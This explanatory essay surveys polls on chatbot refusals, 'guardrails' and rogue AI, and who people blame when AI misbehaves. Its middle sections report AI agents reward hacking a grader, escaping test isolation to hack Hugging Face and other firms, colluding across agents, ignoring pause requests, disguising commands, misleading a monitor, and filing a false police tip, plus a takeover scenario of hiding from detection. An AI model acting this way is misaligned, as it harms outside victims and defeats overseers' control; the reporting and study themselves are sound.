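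Companies should be careful about adopting the most popular refusal, since people may have liked it partly because they didn't realize it was a refusal. An episode with Fable 5 suggests how they might react if they found out. Fortune (2026) reported that a safeguard against helping to develop advanced language models weakened the model's answers without notifying users. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what someone asks or make clear that it won't, and the company decided to make the safeguard visible.

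Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models rarely used partial compliance. Reward models, the programs that score replies during post-training, often ranked it last, and some gave their highest scores to flat refusals when the user had a harmful motive. So developers may be training models to refuse in the way people like least. But scoring an open refusal above a disguised one may also reward honesty over a pleasant experience.

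### What people want chatbots to refuse

For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans online in March 2024. They asked respondents to rate how important four features were in choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

| Feature | US average | German average |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
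| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promoting positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Both groups cared more about accuracy and safety than about having a chatbot promote an ideal society. This suggests that people distinguish between safeguards by their purpose. It doesn't show whether people also consider how safeguards work, because the safety question mentioned only "measures", which covers both trained refusals and external filters.

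People who supported free speech more strongly also rated safety measures more highly. Studies of social media have often found the opposite, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard a chatbot's output as speech in the human sense. The pattern could also arise because some people give high ratings to everything.

Importance ratings can't show what people would forbid. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked 1,082 US adult citizens in April whether "publicly available AI tools should or should not be allowed" to do 15 things. Each person saw ten of the 15, chosen at random. The selected results below omit "don't know" and "prefer not to say" answers.

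| What the AI tool would do | Should be allowed | Should not be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Generate sexually explicit content of children | 2% | 92% |
| Give instructions for making illegal drugs | 4% | 86% |
| Encourage self-harm or give instructions for it | 4% | 86% |
| Generate hate speech against protected groups | 5% | 85% |
| Give instructions for making weapons | 7% | 76% |
| Recommend how people should vote | 8% | 73% |
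| Give definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans | 18% | 59% |
| Give medical information without a definitive diagnosis | 27% | 54% |
| Give personalized legal advice | 27% | 45% |
| Give advice on investments and finance | 39% | 34% |

Americans largely agree about the most harmful requests, but many also want restrictions on ordinary uses of chatbots. More than half would not allow chatbots to give medical information, even without a diagnosis. In the same survey, 30% had used AI for health advice and another 22% would consider it. Some people may want to forbid a service they use themselves. Others may have taken "medical information" to mean something more official than a chatbot's answer to a question about a headache.

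The word "allowed" also leaves open who should set the limits. Someone who chose "should not be allowed" might want the company to train the model differently or the government to pass a law. Because the question is about publicly available tools, a respondent who opposed weapons instructions could still accept an arrangement like Mythos, in which vetted organizations get a less restricted model.

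### What a poll about "guardrails" counts

Polls that use the word "guardrails" are even harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues use it for rules and procedures that govern how a language model behaves, and in Poireault's headline it refers to Fable 5's new classifier, but political pollsters usually mean something else.

AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred "regulatory guardrails", while 6% favored no regulation. The institute campaigns for AI regulation. In *The AI Safety Majority*, the institute's poll of 1,007 likely voters, the guardrails were for data centers and covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and protections for workers. Voters preferred a local data center with these guardrails to a ban by 47% to 38%, but a supporter might have cared about only one of the five.

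Pollsters sometimes add the word "guardrails" when they summarize their results. Harbath, in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, writes that voters "want guardrails" after reporting that 81% consider it essential or important for presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. A voter worried only about their job could agree without having any view on what chatbots should refuse. Whittaker (2026), in *Proceed with Caution*, also uses the word to sum up what 1,000 registered voters wanted from policymakers on AI, social media and data centers.

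Suppose 81% of voters want guardrails, and equal numbers have in mind job protection, limits on data centers, and chatbots that refuse to explain how to make weapons. If each voter wants only one of these, each policy has 27% support. But many people probably want several, and YouGov's results show that huge majorities support some restrictions. To find out which guardrails people support, a pollster would have to name both the safeguard and who should impose it, and YouGov's question named only the safeguard.

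## What going rogue means to the public and to researchers

"Going rogue", like "guardrails", is a loose phrase. It can suggest a film robot turning on its makers, and in 2026 journalists used it both for AI agents that attacked another company and for a model that filled in a police web form. By the time pollsters asked Americans about the dangers of AI that September, several companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' computers.

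### Fear of AI and fear of the people who use it

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026), 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm, while 12% gave no opinion and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm.

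These results are consistent if many people imagine a person, such as a terrorist or a dictator, using AI to cause the disaster. Neither 73% nor 33% is the share of Americans who fear a machine rebellion. The survival question, which produced the 73%, covered any threat from AI, and the 33% could leave out people who are very afraid of autonomous agents but slightly more afraid of criminals.

The poll also found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Fifty-three percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. Ninety-one percent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate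 their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. We can't tell from these answers which danger people had in mind, since a safety standard could guard against criminals as well as disobedient software.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults from the same month. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Seventeen percent were "almost certain" that it could, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60% of Donald Trump's. Only 26% of respondents thought that AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt, and 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause in development.

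"Terrified" overstates the poll's findings. People can judge a risk to be moderate without feeling much fear. "Could destroy" is also weaker than "will destroy", so some of the 17% may only have been certain that a catastrophe is possible.

Few studies have asked members of the public to describe a rogue AI in their own words. The metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected come closest, but they are ambiguous. A genie can be a servant who grants wishes, one who grants them too literally, or one who can't be put back in the bottle. Even people who follow the subject use "going rogue" in different ways. In the comments on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), an essay about the most serious incident of the summer, one reader wrote of agents "going rogue to complete a task". Another doubted that "rogue agency" was a good description of a system that was simply trying very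 hard to complete its task.

### Five cases behind the phrase

The commenters were disagreeing about what kind of failure they were looking at. The table separates five cases, with a rough test for each.

| Case | Test |
|---|---|
| **Misuse:** a person uses the system to do harm | Did someone want this harm done? |
| **Misconfiguration:** someone sets up a test or tool wrongly | Would the same actions have been harmless in the setup that people intended? |
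| **Rule-breaking:** an agent crosses a limit to finish its task | Did it have good evidence of the limit and carry on, but only as far as the task required? |
| **Gaming the grade:** a model has learned to pursue a high score | Does it keep going when the work is done but the score seems in doubt? |
| **Unintended ends:** a model pursues something its developer did not intend, and may hide it | Does it work toward something that helps with neither the task nor the score? |

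One incident can fit several rows, because a badly configured test may give a reckless agent its chance. Concealment alone doesn't prove that a model has goals of its own, since a model that cheats for a better score also has a reason to hide the evidence.

Companies make similar distinctions. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic used "sabotage" for harmful autonomous actions by a model and excluded cases where deliberate human misuse is central. It also excluded milder misalignment, such as flattering users or writing code that merely passes a test. In a set of case studies, Anthropic reserves "agentic misalignment" for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model.

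Most of Quinnipiac's respondents ranked misuse as the greater danger, and it is already happening. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. In such cases, the problem is that the AI might do what it is told. Making a model more obedient would reduce the risk of rebellion but could make misuse easier.

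### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way that earns a higher reward or makes the reward easier to get, as a primary cause. Most of the agents had already found the correct answer to their task by cheating. After reading about the test online, they concluded that the grading software would also check how they had found the answer, and in many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had it. OpenAI's version of the software did not include that check, so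 the attack did not improve their scores.

This incident fits gaming the grade better than ordinary rule-breaking, because an agent working only to produce the answer would have submitted it and stopped. Training may have encouraged the behavior. In a later review, OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it. The test also gave agents a lot of time to misbehave. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

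The agents were not supposed to be able to talk to each other. Cotra investigated the incident with METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 had worked together on the attack. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others.

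By the test in the table, this comes close to unintended ends, because the agents were giving up their own scores. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own task and tried to gain access and information for the group. But much of the cooperation was aimed at fooling the grader, and the group was far from following a single plan. Agents interfered with each other's work, and some ignored requests to pause.

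The agents also tampered with evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts that Cotra and the other investigators examined, an agent ran one command while making it look as though it was running another. The investigators concluded that the agents were trying to fool the automated grader, not people. That is only partly reassuring, since a human investigator would have relied on the same transcripts.

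One of Cotra's readers asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on a computer with no connections. The test computers needed to install software, so OpenAI had connected them to an internal service with its own internet access, and the agents reached the internet through it. An OpenAI team had seen some of the unauthorized messages and internet use in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed.

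### Why Anthropic changed its mind about Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three break-ins by Claude models and later a fourth. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard security test in which the player breaks into a fictional organization's computer to retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. As a result, the models attacked real organizations.

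In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) According to the company, Claude had believed that the real systems were part of the exercise, and this belief was arguably reasonable. That would make the incidents almost pure cases of misconfiguration.

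Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this defense in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company still held that the break-ins would not have happened if the environment had been isolated as intended. But it now called the models' behavior misaligned, because the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish the exercise.

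In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before the repository removed it, and Claude used access gained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the internet it was using was simulated.

To test whether that was an honest mistake, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of its steps.

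The researchers then replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but its behavior hardly changed, and it still took the out-of-bounds action in about 45% of replays. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet made it abandon the original route every time, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

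A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects that a model keeps going partly because it has already started. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the popular image of AI as a cunning rebel, but it would not reduce the harm to the database's owner.

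The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional company's name. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cited this as a hopeful sign in July, but when it replayed the incident, the model usually carried on, so stopping may have been luck. Lin's distinction between a single sample and everything a model might do also applies to good behavior. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

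Anthropic found no attempt in the four cases to hide evidence or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned task. As far as one can tell from the company's own investigation, that rules out the most alarming case in the table. METR has agreed to investigate independently. But Mythos 5 seems to have been franker about possible harm when it was told its answer was private. When researchers interrupted it and asked about possible real-world harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, compared with 27% when they told it the answer was private.

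Misconfiguration can't explain everything Mythos 5 did that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model again took unauthorized actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

A human decision is also part of the explanation. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic compared a version that had practiced accepting failure on impossible tasks with one that hadn't. It chose the version without that practice, which employees found much more usable, and now calls leaving out the training a mistake.

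### Google, Meta and a false murder tip

In a similar case in May 2026, Google's Gemini models broke into three companies' servers during a security exercise run by Irregular, the testing firm whose environment Claude had also used. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes the breaches to human error in setting up the test and reports that Gemini apparently retrieved no information. Meta disclosed another such case in August. According to the newsletter Cybersecurity Docket, one of Meta's models hacked another company after a testing partner's mistake gave the model access it should not have had.

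Both cases pass the test for misconfiguration, but so did Anthropic's when it first reported them. Misconfiguration explains how a model got out but not why it kept going. To tell whether Gemini or Meta's model was also reckless, researchers would have to know what signs each had seen that its situation was real and whether clearer signs would have stopped it.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police was a stranger case. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" (also reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026) when it came across a page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. Claude wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

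According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

The model broke no explicit rule about forms, and there is no sign that it was trying to deceive the police for some purpose of its own. It had to perform a typical task for the page, which for a tip form means sending a tip. Poor instructions are therefore the best explanation. But a sensible person with the same instructions would not have invented a witness to a murder, so the model's judgment was also at fault. None of the five tests catches this well, because they check for broken limits and hidden aims, and this was a false statement that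 nobody had thought to forbid.

### Headlines and reports

The word "breakout" suggests that something inside forced its way through a barrier, which is accurate for OpenAI's agents because they did get past controls. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, also reported that the agents did so to cheat on a test, and later investigations largely confirmed this. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) makes the attack sound like an accident. OpenAI did not intend the attack, but the agents worked toward it for days.

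*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes the phrase "went rogue" to the company. The article also quotes a statement in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the event "a significant security incident". "Went rogue" puts the model at the center of the story, while Altman's phrase could describe an incident that didn't involve AI, such as the theft of a laptop. Neither phrase conveys that the models were trying to get a high score.

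The dramatic headlines fit the Anthropic and Google cases less well. The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, describes an escape, but Claude had used a connection that people had left open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* corrects this, saying the cause was "not a model deciding to break out". That is right about how Claude reached the internet, but it doesn't explain why Claude behaved so badly once there.

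Headlines described Google's case differently. Moon (2026) is titled *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, while Sabin (2026) is titled *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. The Wall Street Journal's headline, on the story that Kerns cites, used the phrase "first known breakout" by Google's AI. Moon blames a misconfiguration by the testing partner in the summary one line below the headline, so people who read that far would have come away with a different picture from those who read only the headline.

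The Philadelphia case shows how a headline can also change what people think a complaint is about. TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* says the police called the "rogue behavior" unacceptable, which gave its readers the impression that the complaint was about the AI. Bot Mutiny reports that the police were complaining about the company, and used "unacceptable" to describe its delay in detecting and reporting the tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also describes criticism of how long the company took. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) says Anthropic notified the police on October 7, nearly twelve weeks after the tip.

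### Do researchers see motives that aren't there?

Some researchers think their colleagues make the same mistake as the headline writers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, examines studies of scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. It compares these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", many people thought she had invented a phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs.

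Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming has similar weaknesses, including relying on anecdotes, too few control conditions and unclear theories. In one well-known story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a TaskRabbit worker would solve a puzzle for it. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

They also object that a menacing cover story can make an ordinary result look sinister. Suppose researchers tell a model both to finish a set of problems and to let itself be shut down. If it sometimes finishes the problems, they may report that it resists shutdown. A model that wavers between recommending two desserts because its instructions similarly conflict has the same problem, but nobody would consider it dangerous.

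Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make related criticisms of research that describes AI failures in human terms. They point out that the same output can come from confusion about instructions, playing a role, a learned habit of finishing tasks or a real internal goal, and that many experiments can't tell these apart. Measurements can also depend heavily on the scoring method. When they scored the same answers with different automated judges and cutoffs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

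In another experiment, researchers trained a small model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and design. Nearly 6% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. Studies of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad bad effects, therefore need to show that harmful training data causes more misalignment than data that is merely odd.

Neither group dismisses the danger. Summerfield and colleagues accept that training with badly specified rewards could in principle produce harmful and deceptive behavior, and Gupta and colleagues want the strength of the evidence to match the strength of the claim. That standard is reasonable, and it affects how to read several earlier findings. For example, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes the blackmail in its fictional tests came partly from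 online text that portrays AI as evil. If so, the tests don't show how often a model would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office.

The criticisms apply only partly to the incidents of 2026. The models attacked real organizations, so the objection that the harm existed only in a contrived story does not apply. But people had asked the models to break into something and had removed safeguards so that the models could do it, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often a model would do the same during ordinary work, such as helping someone with a spreadsheet.

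Anthropic's later assessment also has some of the controls that the critics ask for, since the researchers varied the evidence the model saw and measured whether its behavior changed. In another experiment, they built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight ordinary Claude models they tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had deliberately trained to be more willing to game its grading did so in 38% of runs. This is fairly good evidence that such training can lead to attacks, and the researchers could gather it without knowing the model's motives.

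People can read too much innocence into a model's behavior, as well as too much malice. Most criticism of anthropomorphism concerns people who see malice in a machine, but in July Anthropic gave Claude a human excuse by taking its statements about a simulation as proof of an innocent mistake. The company later regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

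Similar caution applies to Cotra's account of "peer altruism" among OpenAI's agents. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication grew out of training that taught agents to work together on shared tasks. Although their messages read like those of a loyal team, the agents may have been applying a learned habit of teamwork where it didn't belong.

The main reply to the critics is that this explanation makes the agents less like people but no less dangerous, because harm doesn't require a human-like motive. A model that plays the part of a blackmailer can send a real threat if someone connects it to a real email account. Mythos 5's reasoning included claims that everything was simulated, and these misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, apparently by accident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the claims and about 50% when the researchers removed them.

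Some researchers think failures of this kind could soon lead to an AI takeover. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned of a takeover. One worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. OpenAI found this kind of behavior on a much smaller scale.

Cotra describes how an AI takeover might happen. Agents would set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and then draw in newer and more capable models while the company handed more of its work to AI. Cotra writes that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the simpler cheating of six months earlier.

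The 50% is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring progress toward a takeover. The agents had not tried hard to hide from people or to outlast their test, and the plan Cotra describes would require both. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have done more to hide if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a grader. Much depends on whether developers can stop rewarding this behavior faster than their models' abilities grow. Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident provides some encouraging evidence, as Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But 30% is still a lot, and Anthropic's checks before release had failed to reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave.

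### What the public picture gets right

People who fear that an AI system could escape its makers' control and harm outsiders are right that this can happen. OpenAI calls the incident evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Some of the people who know these systems best share the 73%'s worry about human survival, so that worry isn't simply a confusion caused by films. The incidents don't show how likely such a catastrophe is, and experts who agree on the facts about them can still disagree about the likelihood.

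The public is also right to worry about people. Quinnipiac's question treats people and autonomous agents as separate dangers, but the two were closely connected in 2026. Although no one told the agents to attack those companies, people had given them tasks that called for hacking, run them without the usual safeguards and, in several cases, left a connection open. Respondents who gave different answers could have been thinking of the same event.

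The popular picture of rogue AI is least reliable about motive. People who expect a rogue AI to hate its makers or long for freedom would look for hostility, and might relax if they found none. Mythos 5 showed no hostility and kept insisting that nothing around it was real. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a check that their grader didn't make. If the danger comes from what training rewards, a friendly manner is poor evidence that a model is safe.

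The image of an AI escaping from a cage is also half right. Anthropic judged that better isolation would have prevented its four incidents, so people who ask why nobody unplugged the computer have a point. But an agent that books travel or repairs a company's software has to be connected to other systems. In the UK test, Mythos 5 misbehaved while it had permission to use the internet, so stronger isolation would not have helped.

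## Whom people blame and trust when an AI misbehaves

After the break-ins of summer 2026, most people in Britain blamed the AI companies. In August, YouGov asked the public who was most responsible when AI systems gain unauthorized access to the internet and to other organizations' computers during internal testing.

| Most responsible | Share of Britons |
|---|---|
| the company that built and deployed the AI system | 56% |
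| the individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| the government or regulators | 8% |
| the company whose systems the AI breached | 7% |
| don't know | 14% |

All age groups blamed the company about equally often (55% to 58%), though people over 65 blamed individual researchers more often than others did (21%, against 10% to 14%). YouGov's article gives no sample size, so small differences mean little. The answers add up to 99%, which suggests that respondents could not choose the AI itself, so we can't tell from this survey whether anyone thought the AI was at fault.

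The first answer also combines building an AI system with deploying it. An earlier YouGov survey of 18,000 consumers in 17 markets asked about the two separately. According to Research Live's *Brands deemed ‘most to blame’ for chatbot errors, study suggests*, 54% thought the company using a chatbot was responsible for the accuracy of its information, 26% thought the chatbot's developer was, and only 3% chose the customer.

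To prevent more incidents, 64% of the Britons in the August survey wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes, and 61% wanted stricter government regulation of testing. Fewer supported independent audits before deployment (42%) or industry self-regulation (24%). Audits may have seemed less relevant because the break-ins happened during testing, before some of the models were on sale.

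Only 8% blamed the government most, but 61% wanted stricter regulation. These answers are consistent, just as people can blame a driver for a crash and still want a speed limit. In the Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2023), the most common answer in Britain to who should make sure AI is used safely was an independent regulator, chosen by 41%.

### Does seeing a mind in AI lead people to blame it?

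When researchers do let people blame the AI, it gets a small share. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people read about failures based on real events, such as an AI that put high-status people first in line for COVID-19 vaccines, and divided the responsibility among four parties. On average, they gave 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share.

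To test whether seeing a mind in an AI causes people to blame it, Joo described the AI to some participants as if it were a person. In one experiment, the description was of a tall 30-year-old man named Tay who liked coffee and had a dog. Blame for the AI rose from 2.4 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. Participants rated each party separately this time, and they did not blame the company or the programmer any less.

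In another experiment, 101 people again had to divide 100% of the blame. A human-like description raised the AI's share from 5.8% to 10.2%, while the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. Joo warns that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. But because the shares had to add up to 100%, any extra blame for the AI had to reduce someone else's share. The results are also weaker than they look, because Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests would give *p*-values between 0.08 and 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Joo also hadn't predicted that the company would be the one to receive less blame.

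Research on robots is consistent with Joo's first two studies. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failure. In another experiment, a robot that behaved autonomously got more of the blame or credit for a result, even when its autonomy had not directly contributed to that result.

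General beliefs about AI minds seem to matter less. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US adults to act as jurors in cases such as a faked kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a business's data. Each person judged two cases, and 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. Blame was at most weakly correlated with how much planning and self-control people attributed to the AI systems they used themselves (0.12) or how much pain and pleasure (0.11), and neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

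These results can fit with Joo's, because Joo asked about the mind of the AI in the story and Nguyen and colleagues asked about AI that people used every day. A juror might think the fictional system acted on its own without thinking the same of ChatGPT. Hou and colleagues' wording experiment was inconclusive on this point for language models.

People can also blame an AI without thinking it has feelings. One juror gave the AI most of the fault because it had deleted data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it some fault for revealing confidential text, but less than the company, because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". People also blame corporations, though few think a corporation can feel pain. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared blame for people, corporations and AI agents, and Nguyen and colleagues describe a study of this kind that found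 fairly similar blame for all three.

### Manipulation with and without a manipulator

Interviews in *The Siren Song of LLMs* show what people can mean when they say a chatbot is at fault. The researchers showed 34 people, most of them young, pairs of chatbot replies in 11 situations. One reply in each pair contained a manipulative pattern, such as flattery or an unrequested product recommendation. Participants said whether either reply seemed manipulative and, if so, who was responsible.

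Their answers depended on what the chatbot had done. When it posed as a licensed mental health counselor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When it supported an answer with academic references that were probably invented, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. This difference makes some technical sense, because a company can decide whether its chatbot may claim to have a license, while a model can invent a plausible reference without being asked for one. Developers still choose how hard to train against invented references, so blaming the model doesn't absolve the company of responsibility.

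Participants also explained the replies differently. Some thought the model was trying to persuade them, while others insisted it was only predicting text. A third group said it had no inner life but still described it as caring or disappointed. One person suspected the company was "intentionally" making the model behave this way. Another blamed the model because it "might have bias", which sounds more like a complaint about a faulty product than an accusation against a mind.

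The researchers' claim that these explanations shape whom people hold responsible is plausible, but it is based on their interpretation of the interviews, not on a count of whom each theory's believers blamed. Asking people whether a reply is "manipulative or deceptive" may also have encouraged them to look for someone with a motive.

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 people about ChatGPT for *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, which defines deception as any false or misleading output, intended or not. The most common problems were oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated ones (42%). Participants held developers and the platforms that host the chatbot responsible, and users to a lesser extent. Their views on responsibility varied with their education and with how often they thought ChatGPT misled them, but not with age or gender.

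Zhan and colleagues also interviewed 12 of these people and found that blame and trust can change independently. Interviewees became more cautious after noticing misleading answers, but some came to trust ChatGPT more as they learned what it was good for.

### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

A court can't make a chatbot pay damages, so any blame people would give an AI has to go to someone else. To study this, Nguyen and colleagues told their mock jurors after the first verdict that the AI was not a legal person and could not be at fault. The jurors then divided the fault again.

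Three of them had given the same first verdict in a case about a leaked manuscript, but they revised it in different ways.

| Verdict | Victim | Company deploying the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror who gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror who kept everyone else in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
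| Juror who shifted blame to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the company should answer for everything its AI does, then blame went to the wrong party in 71 of the 97 verdicts (73%) in which jurors had faulted the AI. But that count includes jurors who only scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. Without them, the victim or user got more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). Some of these jurors may simply have changed their minds on a second look.

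The shift can cost a victim money. Many US states reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. For a loss of $100,000, the juror in the last row would cut the award from $90,000 to $75,000. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing.

Thinking of AI as a mere tool can shift blame too, onto the people who work with it. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which about 1,800 people in total read about bank employees making harmful mistakes over loans. Participants held an employee more responsible when the employee's partner was an AI than when it was another human. In one study, the average responsibility rating was 66 out of 100 with an AI partner and 51 with a human one. Participants did this even when they imagined being the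 employee themselves.

The effect was explained by people's belief that the AI had less freedom to act, which made the human seem to be the one who could have done otherwise. How much of a mind people saw in the AI did not explain it. The studies compared members of a team, so they don't show how much people would blame the bank or the AI's developer. Still, they make it doubtful that teaching people to see AI as a machine would lead them to blame the company more, since they might blame the loan officer instead.

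### A chatbot's promise to a grieving passenger

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the idea that a chatbot could be responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after booking, but employees later said that they couldn't. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports that Moffatt sought the $880 difference.

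In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In its decision of February 14, 2024, the tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there (Sookman, 2024). It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot.

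The phrase "separate legal entity" was the tribunal's interpretation of Air Canada's argument, although people often retell the case as though the airline had claimed that its chatbot was a person. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a law firm, notes that an employee represented the airline and that apparently nobody presented evidence about what kind of chatbot it was or who had programmed it. The tribunal could decide the case without knowing whether the chatbot looked up its answer, predicted it or followed a script.

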